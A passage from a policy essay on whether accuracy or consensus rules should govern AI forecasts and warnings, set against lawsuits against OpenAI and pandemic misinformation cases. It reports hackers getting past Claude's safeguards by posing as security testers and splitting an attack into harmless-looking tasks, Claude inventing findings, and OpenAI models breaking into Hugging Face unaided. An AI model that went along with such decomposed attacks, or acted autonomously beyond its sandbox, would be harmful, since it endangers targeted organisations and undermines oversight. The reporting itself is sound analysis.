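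OpenAI's behaviour so far does not suggest that legal pressure has silenced it. On 4 August a group of state attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they complained that OpenAI had not confirmed that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure or isolated. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a forthcoming model. Under its framework, OpenAI must have safeguards for a model at that level even during development. But the announcement came before California sued, and it is too soon to tell whether companies have become more guarded since the suit.

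Companies also have reasons to warn besides legal ones. Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the rules OpenAI had requested could burden smaller competitors and protect OpenAI's lead. A company that wants such rules has to persuade lawmakers that the danger is real. It would probably still issue some warnings despite considerable legal risk, but the warnings that serve its interests are not necessarily the ones the public most needs.

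### Florida's suit and the direction of the accusations

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. California sued five months later, by which time at least eight states were suing over harm from ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair trade practices and one for fraudulent misrepresentation. The case is about everyday users, not catastrophic risk. In the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as trustworthy and safe for teenagers, ran advertisements that did not mention that it can make mistakes, and knew the product was dangerous.

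The accusations are alike in one respect.

| Who complained | What OpenAI had said or implied | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February | It was following its safety framework | Reassuring |
| Florida, June | ChatGPT is safe and reliable | Reassuring |
| Group of attorneys general, August | Its test environment was secure and isolated | Reassuring |
| California, November | It monitored its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes | Reassuring |

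None of these complaints is about an alarming statement, although OpenAI had made many. Fortune (2026) reported on the day GPT-5.3-Codex was released that Altman had announced it as the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. According to the more guarded system card, OpenAI gave the model this rating only because it could not rule out that level of capability. A critic could have accused Altman of exaggerating the danger, but the Midas Project objected to the missing safeguards instead.

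California has gone further and treated alarming statements as credible. Its complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see "a meaningful risk" that rapid progress will soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. The state cites this contested forecast as a reason for the court to act.

The pattern is encouraging for anyone worried that officials will punish early warnings about AI, but it rests on a few cases against one company in less than a year. Reassurances are also more likely to lead to a suit, because a broken safeguard leaves victims and evidence, while an exaggerated warning often leaves neither. An official who thought a company was inventing dangers to win favourable rules might sue over its warnings, and the Unfair Competition Law would not limit that official to cases about reassuring statements.

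## What a consensus test would have done to AI warnings and forecasts

The complaints against OpenAI compared the company's assurances with its own rules, records and conduct, not with what most experts believed. None of the AI laws and bills in California, New York, Washington and Brussels uses a consensus test either. Applying one to statements about AI is therefore hypothetical, though California did write such a test for its doctors. Suppose that from the start of 2025 a rule had penalised any public statement about the progress or dangers of AI that contradicted what most experts, or the responsible authority, held at the time. Forecasters made many predictions for specific dates in that period, and enough of those dates have passed to show how the rule would have worked.

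### Who was too slow and who was too fast

An official enforcing the rule would first have had to find out what experts thought. The best source was a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed since mid-2025, made up of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records of predicting world events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In late 2025 an official could have cited that finding against the head of almost any leading AI company.

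In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. The table gives some of the forecasts, including Todd's own as a panel member. FrontierMath is a test of very hard maths problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and Anthropic is a rival of OpenAI that develops the Claude models.

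| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32 per cent (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23 per cent (Todd, well above the average) | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
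| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4 per cent (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
| Year in which AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | 2026 |

The maths forecast was the furthest off. The researchers' question covered problems such as the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was among the few people who had predicted this. He made the forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Most researchers would have sided with Marcus, so the rule would have exposed Schmidt to a penalty and protected people who were wrong by almost three decades.

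But the consensus was sometimes right. Most of Todd's clearest examples come from maths and programming, where progress has been fast and is easy to score. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone who announced in early 2025 that AI would cause mass unemployment within 18 months would have contradicted the consensus and misled people.

Some alarming forecasts also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a scenario in which AI learns to do all the coding at AI companies and then becomes superintelligent, all during 2027. Two of its writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in February, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 per cent in July. But the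 scenario underestimated revenue, so an official could not have given one verdict on the whole document. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

### A forecast of 2050 and a forecast of 2027

In the spring of 2026, the panel's median expert gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) an 80 per cent chance of arriving before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI did arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance of 2039 or earlier. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

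Six months later the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a very different forecast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. It also forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. This means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

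The panel and the AI Futures Project were forecasting different milestones. The panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, be on sale, and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Lifland and colleagues set a higher standard of skill, but their summary of the milestone doesn't mention price or availability. The panel's question also requires more than half of the panellists to agree that AGI exists, so experts who were slow to recognise it would push the date back. These differences probably explain only a small part of the gap of more than 20 years between the forecasts.

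The panel is large and includes many kinds of expert, so an official would probably have taken its median as the consensus and found the AI Futures Project's forecast misleading. But the forecast relied mainly on evidence that appeared after the panel finished answering on 11 May. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

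AI progress had begun to overtake the panel's forecasts while the survey was still open. For one question, the panel forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median answers ranged from 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

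A stricter official might have found no consensus, and the rule would then have penalised nobody. About half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement among experts, and courts have not settled how much disagreement a consensus can include. The official's definition of consensus, rather than anything the AI Futures Project had written, would have determined whether it had misled the public.

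There are still good reasons to doubt the November forecast. METR said it would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the historical one. The forecasters calculated that METR's figures imply AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of that happening by November at less than 4 per cent. They concluded that the model had been wrong, but METR's estimate could also be too high. The forecasters published quickly because they thought it urgent, warned readers of possible errors in the modelling and asked for corrections. None of this counts in a speaker's favour under a consensus test.

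The date of the official's decision would also have mattered. In November 2025, *AI 2027* gained a note explaining that 2027 had been its writers' most likely year and that their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, an official could have used the writers' own grading as proof that their scenario exaggerated. By November, they thought 2027 was likely after all. A forecaster who could face a penalty would have a strong reason not to publish such a grading, although it is one of the best ways for readers to judge a forecast.

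### Anthropic's report of AI-run espionage

The rule would also have covered claims about events that had already happened, if outsiders could not check them. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a handful. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state and said that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. The hackers deceived Claude by posing as security testers and splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

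Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, which at times came several per second. That pace is good evidence that software, not a person typing, was sending Claude its instructions. It is weaker evidence about how much the AI contributed, because one human decision about a target could matter more than thousands of automated scans. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that did not work.

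One statement was false. Anthropic's shorter announcement originally said the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

Security specialists objected mainly that nobody could check the rest, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Anthropic had not named the hackers' tools or published any indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have reached them. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published such indicators for another group that it believed was using AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The researcher Daniel Card called the report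 a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

An official who polled security specialists that month might well have found that most of them doubted Anthropic's claim about the AI's share of the work. But their objections showed only that outsiders could see no support for the claim. The specialists had no evidence that the true figure was lower.

Events in 2026 settled part of the argument by showing that state-linked hackers use these models and that AI agents can carry out much of an intrusion themselves. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had found a Russia-linked group using Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise and cited a Microsoft investigation that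 pointed to the same hackers, and security experts largely applauded. In July OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face without a human attacker directing them.

Neither case shows how much Claude did on its own in September 2025, or whether Anthropic was right about who ran that campaign. They also give little evidence of how common such attacks are, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable the company found, not as typical misuse. Anthropic could probably settle the percentage by checking its logs, but polling other experts would not settle it.

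A penalty in 2025 might have kept the later report from being published. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned in September 2026 that companies would stop sharing such cases unless somebody encouraged or required them to. The indicators in the later report addressed the critics' main complaint, although Anthropic may have included them for other reasons.

### The ransomware statistic that MIT withdrew

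Some alarms about AI deserved to fail a consensus test. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (April 2025) that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks. Two of the four writers worked at MIT's business school and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

Their data did not support the claim. Of 2,811 recorded attacks, they attributed 2,272, or 80.83 per cent, to criminal groups that they believed used AI. That number is exactly the sum of all the attacks they list for eight groups, including 815 by LockBit and 548 by RansomHub. They counted every attack by those groups as AI-driven without showing that AI played a part in any particular one. Their evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. They cited US government advisories, but Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*,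 pointed out that none of these mentions AI.

The figure spread for six months. In September, Sivesind (2025) repeated it uncritically in a trade publication article, *When Ransomware Meets AI*, telling readers that AI had powered the attacks. At the end of October, security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked its methods (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*). MIT soon removed the paper from its website and said a revised version was coming (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*).

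A consensus test might not have caught the error sooner. Until October the paper had MIT's name on it, and an official looking for expert opinion could easily have used it as the benchmark. Anyone who opened the cited advisories could have found the problem in an afternoon. MIT withdrew the paper after specialists criticised it, without any official penalty.

The critics' view would also have made a poor benchmark. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's argument that most attacks still begin with familiar methods such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That argument has held up well, and Anthropic reached much the same conclusion in its 2026 report. But Beaumont also wrote that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". If an official had adopted that claim as the consensus, the rule could have penalised people who later warned about criminals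 using AI for extortion. By September 2026, Anthropic had found suspected members of the ShinyHunters crime group using AI to steal data and threaten their victims.

### When the authority is a politician

When experts disagree, an official may turn to the responsible authority instead, but that authority's position can change with its politics. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and that "the timeline is not years, it is months", as Martin reported. On 14 September President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026).

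Trump's tone soon changed. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, 2026).

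If the rule had used the president's word as its benchmark, a scientist who warned in mid-September that AI could destroy humanity would have counted as spreading a hoax. Two months later, an official would have struggled to say what the president's position was. In November Trump still did not endorse the scientist's warning, but he treated the danger as manageable rather than imaginary. The danger itself had not changed from one to the other in eight weeks. Tanzania's regulator had used the same kind of benchmark against Kwanza Online TV.

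### The case for acting against false claims

False claims about AI may still cause harm. Baum (2018), in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, argued that they could lead people to build a dangerous superintelligence, or to reject a safe one that could have prevented other disasters. Corrections often fail because people remember a falsehood even after they accept that it is false, so he preferred to stop false claims before they spread. His example of a clear falsehood was the psychologist Steven Pinker's remark that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build AGI and the concept was "barely coherent". A survey had already identified 45 AGI projects.

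Anyone could refute Pinker without a consensus by counting the projects. Forecasts are different, and Baum partly recognised this. He accepted that experts often had no consensus about which views on superintelligence were false, and called for "an extra degree of caution". But one definition of misinformation he used covers anything that people present as true and later find to be false, so an honest forecast becomes misinformation when it fails.

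Baum's proposals in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, as summarized by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, work best on claims that somebody can check. He wanted falsehoods to damage the reputations of the people who spread them, and he wanted critics to explain in detail why a claim was wrong. That is roughly what happened to the ransomware paper. He also proposed legal requirements modelled on the US government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris. Those would suit a dispute like the one over the espionage report, in which a company holds the evidence for its own claim.

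His other proposals would have done harm in 2025. He wanted journalists to spend less time on whether misinformation might be correct, which would have given them a reason to ignore Schmidt's forecast. He also proposed building an expert consensus and publicising it. In November 2025 such a campaign would have told people that company leaders' warnings went far beyond what most experts expected. It could also have cited Murphy and colleagues' finding that the median expert gave AI only a 60 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Ten months later, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these problems.

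## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Nobody has yet applied a consensus test to AI forecasts, so most of the evidence on how accuracy rules go wrong comes from the pandemic. Seven of the eight cases below are from that period, and the eighth is California's suit against OpenAI. The time to revision runs from the penalty until the authority changed its position or withdrew the sanction.

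| Speaker and claim | Benchmark | Judge | Sanction | Time to revision | Where the claim stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Wenliang: seven SARS cases in Wuhan | The health commission's announcement | Wuhan police | Reprimand | 11 weeks | Right about a dangerous coronavirus, wrong about SARS |
| People sharing a mask infographic | WHO advice | An Indian fact-checking site | "False information" label on Facebook | The CDC had changed its advice a month before | Percentages unsupported, value of masks still disputed |
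| Kwanza Online TV: elevated risk in Tanzania | Government confirmation | Communications regulator | 11-month suspension | About 10 months | Probably true |
| People saying the virus was man-made | Health agencies' view | Facebook | Removal and strikes | 107 days | Undecided |
| Matthew Knight: COVID-19 is airborne | Not stated, probably official advice | Twitter | Suspension of about a week | The WHO had changed its position 19 days before | True |
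| The BMJ: poor practice at a trial contractor | The impression left on readers | Lead Stories | "Missing context" warning | No revision | Disputed, though nobody found a factual error |
| California doctors advising patients | Scientific consensus and the standard of care | State medical boards | Discipline, up to loss of licence | Repeal a year after the law passed | Untested |
| OpenAI: its testing was secure and monitored | Its own records and conduct | A California court | Penalties and an order, if the state wins | Case pending | Untested |

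Only Knight's claim proved plainly true. Li and Kwanza were right about what mattered most to their audiences, but the other five cases are much weaker evidence against accuracy rules.

### What went wrong more than once

In the first five cases, whoever judged the claim relied on an official position that had fallen behind the evidence or was stated with too much certainty. The Wuhan police and the Tanzanian regulator treated a lack of official confirmation as proof of falsehood. The infographic's fact-checker and Twitter had less excuse, because at least one major health agency had already changed its position. Facebook's ban on the claim that the virus was man-made differs slightly, because the evidence hardly changed while the ban lasted; Facebook had treated an unsettled question as settled.

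Two of these judges also had a stake in which claims were accepted. The Tanzanian regulator belonged to a government whose president had declared the virus gone, and the Wuhan police were trying to keep the city calm. Twitter had no obvious stake in whether the virus was airborne, yet it suspended a doctor who was right. A stake makes a wrongful penalty more likely and harder to undo, but a disinterested moderator using outdated guidance can make the same mistake.

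Nobody in the seven pandemic cases had set a date for reviewing the verdict. The Wuhan police withdrew Li's letter after his death caused public anger. Facebook dropped its entry on the day the US president ordered a new inquiry into the virus's origin, and California repealed its law while doctors were challenging it in court. Knight and the BMJ asked the people who had penalised them to reconsider, without success. This doesn't prove that scheduled reviews would have worked. An authority that quietly corrected its errors every three months would cause few scandals, so its cases would be less likely to appear in a table like this one.

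The BMJ case fits this pattern badly, because the dispute was about how much a journal must do to prevent misreading, and the evidence on the vaccine did not change. The California law tied its definition of misinformation to a consensus that could lag behind the evidence, but at most one doctor is on record as having been disciplined under it, so its main fault was that it left doctors to guess what it prohibited. In the OpenAI case, the speaker is the party with a stake, and the benchmark for accuracy is information that the speaker holds.

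### An invented example

We can't tell how often a rule goes wrong from cases that became known because something went wrong, but we can still work out what a given error rate would mean. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose people make 1,000 statements that contradict the official view, and 50 of them are true. A strict rule penalises 90 per cent of the false statements, or 855, and 60 per cent of the true ones, or 30. An auditor who sampled its 885 penalties would find almost 97 per cent of them correct, although the rule had penalised most of the true statements. A milder rule, which demands better proof that a statement is false, penalises 665 false statements and 10 true ones.

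| | No rule | Milder rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements penalised, out of 950 | 0 | 665 | 855 |
| True statements penalised, out of 50 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Share of penalties that fall on true statements | None | 1.5 per cent | 3.4 per cent |
| Share of unpenalised statements that are true | 5 per cent | 12 per cent | 17 per cent |

Which rule is best depends on how much worse it is to lose a true warning than to miss a falsehood. The strict rule stops 855 falsehoods but loses 30 true warnings, so it does net harm if losing a warning is more than 28.5 times (855 ÷ 30) as bad as missing a falsehood. Compared with the milder rule, it stops 190 more falsehoods and loses 20 more warnings, so it is the better of the two only if the ratio is below 9.5 (190 ÷ 20). The milder rule is the best of the three options between 9.5 and 66.5, and having no rule is best above 66.5.

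These thresholds depend on how many dissenters are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 statements were true, the strict rule would be better than no rule up to a ratio of 148.5. If 200 were true, it would do net harm above a ratio of 6. An official has to estimate that number before choosing a rule, and will probably base the estimate on the official view. Someone wrongly confident in that view will therefore expect few dissenters to be right and see little risk in a strict rule.

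The example also counts every penalty on a false statement as correct, though some false statements are reasonable readings of the evidence. If 100 of the 950 false statements are reasonable and the strict rule penalises 90 of them, its wrongful penalties rise from 30 to 120, or 13.6 per cent of all its penalties.

Penalising a speaker does not always stop the warning from spreading. Li was reprimanded, but screenshots of his message kept circulating and reached a health official in Taiwan. A label does even less harm, because readers can still see the statement and ignore the label. The ratio should be lower where a warning has many copies or the sanction is mild, and higher where only one person can report the information.

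### Silence and false alarms

The figures leave out statements that people never make because they fear a penalty. If the strict rule also deterred ten more true warnings, it would lose 40 instead of 30, and the ratio at which it did net harm would fall from 28.5 to about 21. If it mostly discouraged people who were wrong, the ratio would rise. Careful people with partial evidence are probably easier to discourage than committed promoters of false cures, some of whom misspelled words to get past Facebook's moderators, but nobody has measured the difference.

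False alarms are a reason to have a strict rule. A true warning helps only if people act on it, and they are less likely to act if most warnings they hear are wrong. With no rule, one statement in 20 is true, compared with about one in six among the statements that the strict rule leaves alone. Someone who hears only those has a better reason to listen, although she will hear 20 true warnings instead of 50. The seismologists who dismissed Giuliani's earthquake forecasts made a similar point, since a method that often raises false alarms gives people little reason to leave their homes.

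### Minority research

Disagreement can also be useful when the dissenter is probably wrong, because someone has to keep testing the less popular idea. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, illustrate the model with doctors who choose between an old drug with a known success rate and a new one whose rate they do not know. Each doctor prescribes the drug she thinks is better, then revises her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. In Zollman's simulations, the old option succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent.

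All the doctors could still settle on the worse drug if a run of bad luck with the new one persuaded them to abandon it, because nobody would then be collecting the results that could change their minds. This happened more often in groups where everyone saw everyone else's results. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right, because a few doctors kept using the new drug long enough to find that it was better. Philosophers call this temporary variety "transient diversity".

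Research on stomach ulcers may have gone this way. In 1954 a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and for about two decades few scientists took seriously the idea that bacteria caused ulcers. John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who had treated ulcer patients with antibiotics since 1958, was eventually fined for it. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall later showed that a bacterium was the main cause and won the Nobel Prize in 2005. The 1954 study had used a stain that shows this bacterium poorly. It is less clear that the study led scientists to dismiss the idea, since many may have given up on bacteria before it appeared.

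Rosenstock and colleagues reran the simulations with other settings and found that the advantage of poorly connected groups was fragile. With six researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, it shrank to about two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and vanished at 53 per cent. They concluded that telling scientists to communicate less is bad advice, but that transient diversity is beneficial across models. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this finding to teams in general, and argues that stubborn members, garbled communication and sparse networks can all help because each keeps several solutions under consideration for longer.

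Limiting communication could help when it slows the spread of results on both sides, as a sparse network does. An accuracy rule that tests claims against consensus suppresses only the side that disagrees with the authority, which makes it more likely that everyone abandons the alternative early.

The model, though, is about which options researchers test, and banning a Facebook post does not stop their research. Scientists went on studying aerosols throughout 2020 while the WHO was calling the idea of airborne spread misinformation. The California law came closer to what the model describes, because it applied to the people who advise patients on treatment. Disagreement can also last too long, and patients get worse treatment while it continues. Companies can prolong it on purpose, as tobacco firms did when they funded research on asbestos to raise doubts about whether smoking was a main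 cause of lung disease.

### Mill's argument from fallibility

John Stuart Mill made a more general case against suppressing opinions in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that people who want to suppress an opinion naturally deny that it is true, but they could be mistaken. If they refuse to let others hear it because they are sure it is false, they treat their own certainty as absolute, so he calls all silencing of discussion "an assumption of infallibility."

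This is too strong as a description of regulators. An official who adopted the strict rule in the invented example could admit that 30 of her penalties would be wrong and still think the tradeoff worthwhile. Governments have to act on uncertain beliefs all the time, and leaving a dangerous falsehood alone is also a decision that might be wrong. Mill anticipated this objection and replied that acting on an opinion that everybody has been free to challenge and has failed to refute is very different from assuming it is true in order to stop people from challenging it.

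That reply is harder to answer because a rule that removes dissent also removes some of the evidence that could show the rule is wrong. The official who accepted 30 errors needs a way to find out whether the true number is 30 or 300. A label leaves the statement where others can examine it, so Mill's objection applies much less to labels than to deletions and suspensions.

Mill also held that suppressing an opinion would be wrong even if we were certain it was false. The pandemic cases give little support to that part of his argument. It is hard to see what the public lost when Facebook deleted the claim that vaccines contain microchips, and people could still discuss it in several other places.

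### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI resembles the early pandemic in that the evidence can change faster than official opinion. Events had nearly overtaken one panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey closed. Governments have also changed their tone on AI within weeks for political reasons. If a court read SB 53's exception for reasonable statements as covering only statements that match the consensus, a company with an unusual warning would face about as much legal risk as a doctor with one would have faced in April 2020 if California's COVID misinformation law had already existed.

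The cases differ in who faces a penalty, because the US laws on AI risk bind developers, not outside critics. They also differ in who holds the evidence. In 2020, scientists in many countries could test whether the virus survived in aerosols. Outsiders usually cannot test a company's unreleased models, and in its complaint the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the models OpenAI is developing are "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. A judge can assess accuracy against the company's own test results instead of official opinion.

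That advantage depends on getting the records, which California says OpenAI has largely withheld. Companies also write some of the standards that others hold them to. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports a pattern in which companies seem to set commitments aside when they conflict with releasing a model. The group campaigns on this subject, and OpenAI disputes its leading example, GPT-5.3-Codex. Still, a company that interprets its own safety framework has at least as strong a stake in the outcome as the Tanzanian regulator had.

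Motives differ as well. Most of the people penalised in the pandemic cases had little to gain by alarming anyone, while an AI company usually has more to gain by reassuring its customers. But a company can also profit from alarm, for instance if it leads to rules that hold back competitors. The California Attorney General's Office calls some of OpenAI's remarks about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving" because they evoked science fiction about rogue AI when, in the state's view, the company had run a foreseeable risk. Describing a machine as uncontrollable can make carelessness look like bad luck, so officials cannot assume a company's warnings are sincere just because its reassurances are suspect.

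Mistakes about AI may also take much longer to discover. The evidence on airborne spread was strong enough to change the WHO's position in about 13 months, and a claim that a model can complete a certain task may be settled within weeks. But a forecast of catastrophe could remain untested for decades, so a wrongful penalty on it might never be recognised.

The burden of acting on a mistaken warning also varies more in the AI cases than in the pandemic cases. Li's classmates could protect themselves with a mask, and the doctor who thought the virus was airborne could tell a patient to open a window. Some AI warnings call for something similarly easy, such as reporting incidents, but others call for a company to stop training a model. Acting on a false warning of that second kind is a much greater burden, which strengthens the argument for a strict rule, but the losses from ignoring a correct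 one could be far larger than any in the pandemic cases, which weakens it.

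## Deciding which statements can be penalised

Lawmakers can prevent some wrongful penalties through a rule's wording, by deciding whether it covers forecasts, which date's evidence counts, what the state has to prove and whom the rule binds. US securities and advertising law already has rules on these questions, because companies selling shares or products often make claims about things nobody knows for certain. In each case, wording that protects honest speakers also protects some careless or dishonest ones.

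### Facts, opinions and forecasts

Before a company sells shares to the US public, it must file a registration statement describing its business. Buyers can sue if the document misstates a material fact or omits one that readers needed to avoid being misled, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in its registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares also sued.

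In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that an honest opinion is not an untrue statement of fact, even if it proves wrong. If a chief executive says that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, but a rival launched a sharper one a month ago, her statement is false even if she had not heard about the rival. If she had said "I believe" first, it would have been true, because she did believe it.

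A company can still be liable for an opinion it does not hold, or for one it supports with a false fact. An opinion can also mislead if the company hides something important about its basis. Someone who reads "We believe our conduct is lawful" will assume the company looked into the law properly. The sentence may mislead if the company consulted no lawyer, or if its lawyers had advised the opposite.

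Distinguishing fact from opinion would have helped Kwanza Online TV, because the US embassy's description of Tanzania's risk as "elevated" was a judgement, and the embassy gave part of its basis, the missing national totals. It would not have cleared Li Wenliang, who wrote that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS. The WHO's "FACT CHECK: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" was also a statement of fact, although the evidence supported only an opinion.

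The drawback is that sincere believers in false cures avoid penalties if they present their claims as opinions. Kagan noted that a company can put "we believe" in front of nearly any conclusion, which is why she would not let those words excuse a misleading omission. But someone who says he believes ivermectin cures COVID-19 because his neighbour recovered has disclosed the basis for his belief, so that limit would not apply to him.

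Justice Antonin Scalia thought the majority had gone too far. In his view, "I believe" tells readers only that the speaker thinks she has a good enough basis for her belief, and the majority's test would let buyers challenge any belief that proved wrong by claiming that the speaker had not investigated enough. This is a strong objection to punishing an offhand remark in an interview, and Kagan partly allowed for it by stressing that investors do not expect off-the-cuff judgements in a formal filing. The objection is much weaker when an AI company describes models that outsiders cannot test, because an opinion from the person who knows the facts best implies that she has facts to justify it.

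Omnicare also argued that companies would stop publishing opinions. Kagan replied that sellers have strong economic reasons to speak and can avoid liability by giving an opinion's basis or making clear how tentative it is. Her point about economic reasons does not hold for warnings, since few companies attract customers by describing catastrophes. But a speaker can still avoid liability by adding a sentence or two about a warning's basis or uncertainty.

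### What the speaker knew at the time

In 1978 Judge Henry Friendly rejected a lawsuit for alleging "fraud by hindsight", and American courts have used the phrase ever since. In *Genovese v. Ashley*, for example, an investor called Liberty pointed to billions of dollars in losses that the mortgage company Fannie Mae had recorded in 2008, and argued that Fannie Mae should have recorded them before Liberty invested. A federal appeals court called this a classic example of hindsight. With more foresight Fannie Mae might have acted earlier, but a lack of foresight was not fraud.

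Judges find this principle hard to follow. *Fraud by Hindsight* (Gulati, Rachlinski and Langevoort, 2004) gives the example of a company that promises to add voice recognition to its word processor within six months and misses the deadline. People who learn of the failure infer that voice recognition is harder than it looks, then assume the managers knew that all along. The paper reviews more than 300 court opinions that used Friendly's phrase and concludes that judges mostly use it to dismiss weak-looking cases early and do little to correct their own hindsight bias. Experiments show that knowing about the bias does not remove it. An accuracy rule should therefore make the judge work from documents written at or before the time of the statement, not just tell the judge to ignore what happened later.

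Under a 1984 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, requires companies to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before making it. According to *The Prior Substantiation Doctrine*, the agency has pursued unsupported claims since a 1972 case against Pfizer, and it always asks advertisers for the documents they relied on. How much evidence a company needs depends partly on the harm a false claim would do, the benefit of a true one and the cost of gathering the evidence. The FTC also considers how much evidence experts think is reasonable, so expert opinion matters, but on a narrower question than whether the claim is right.

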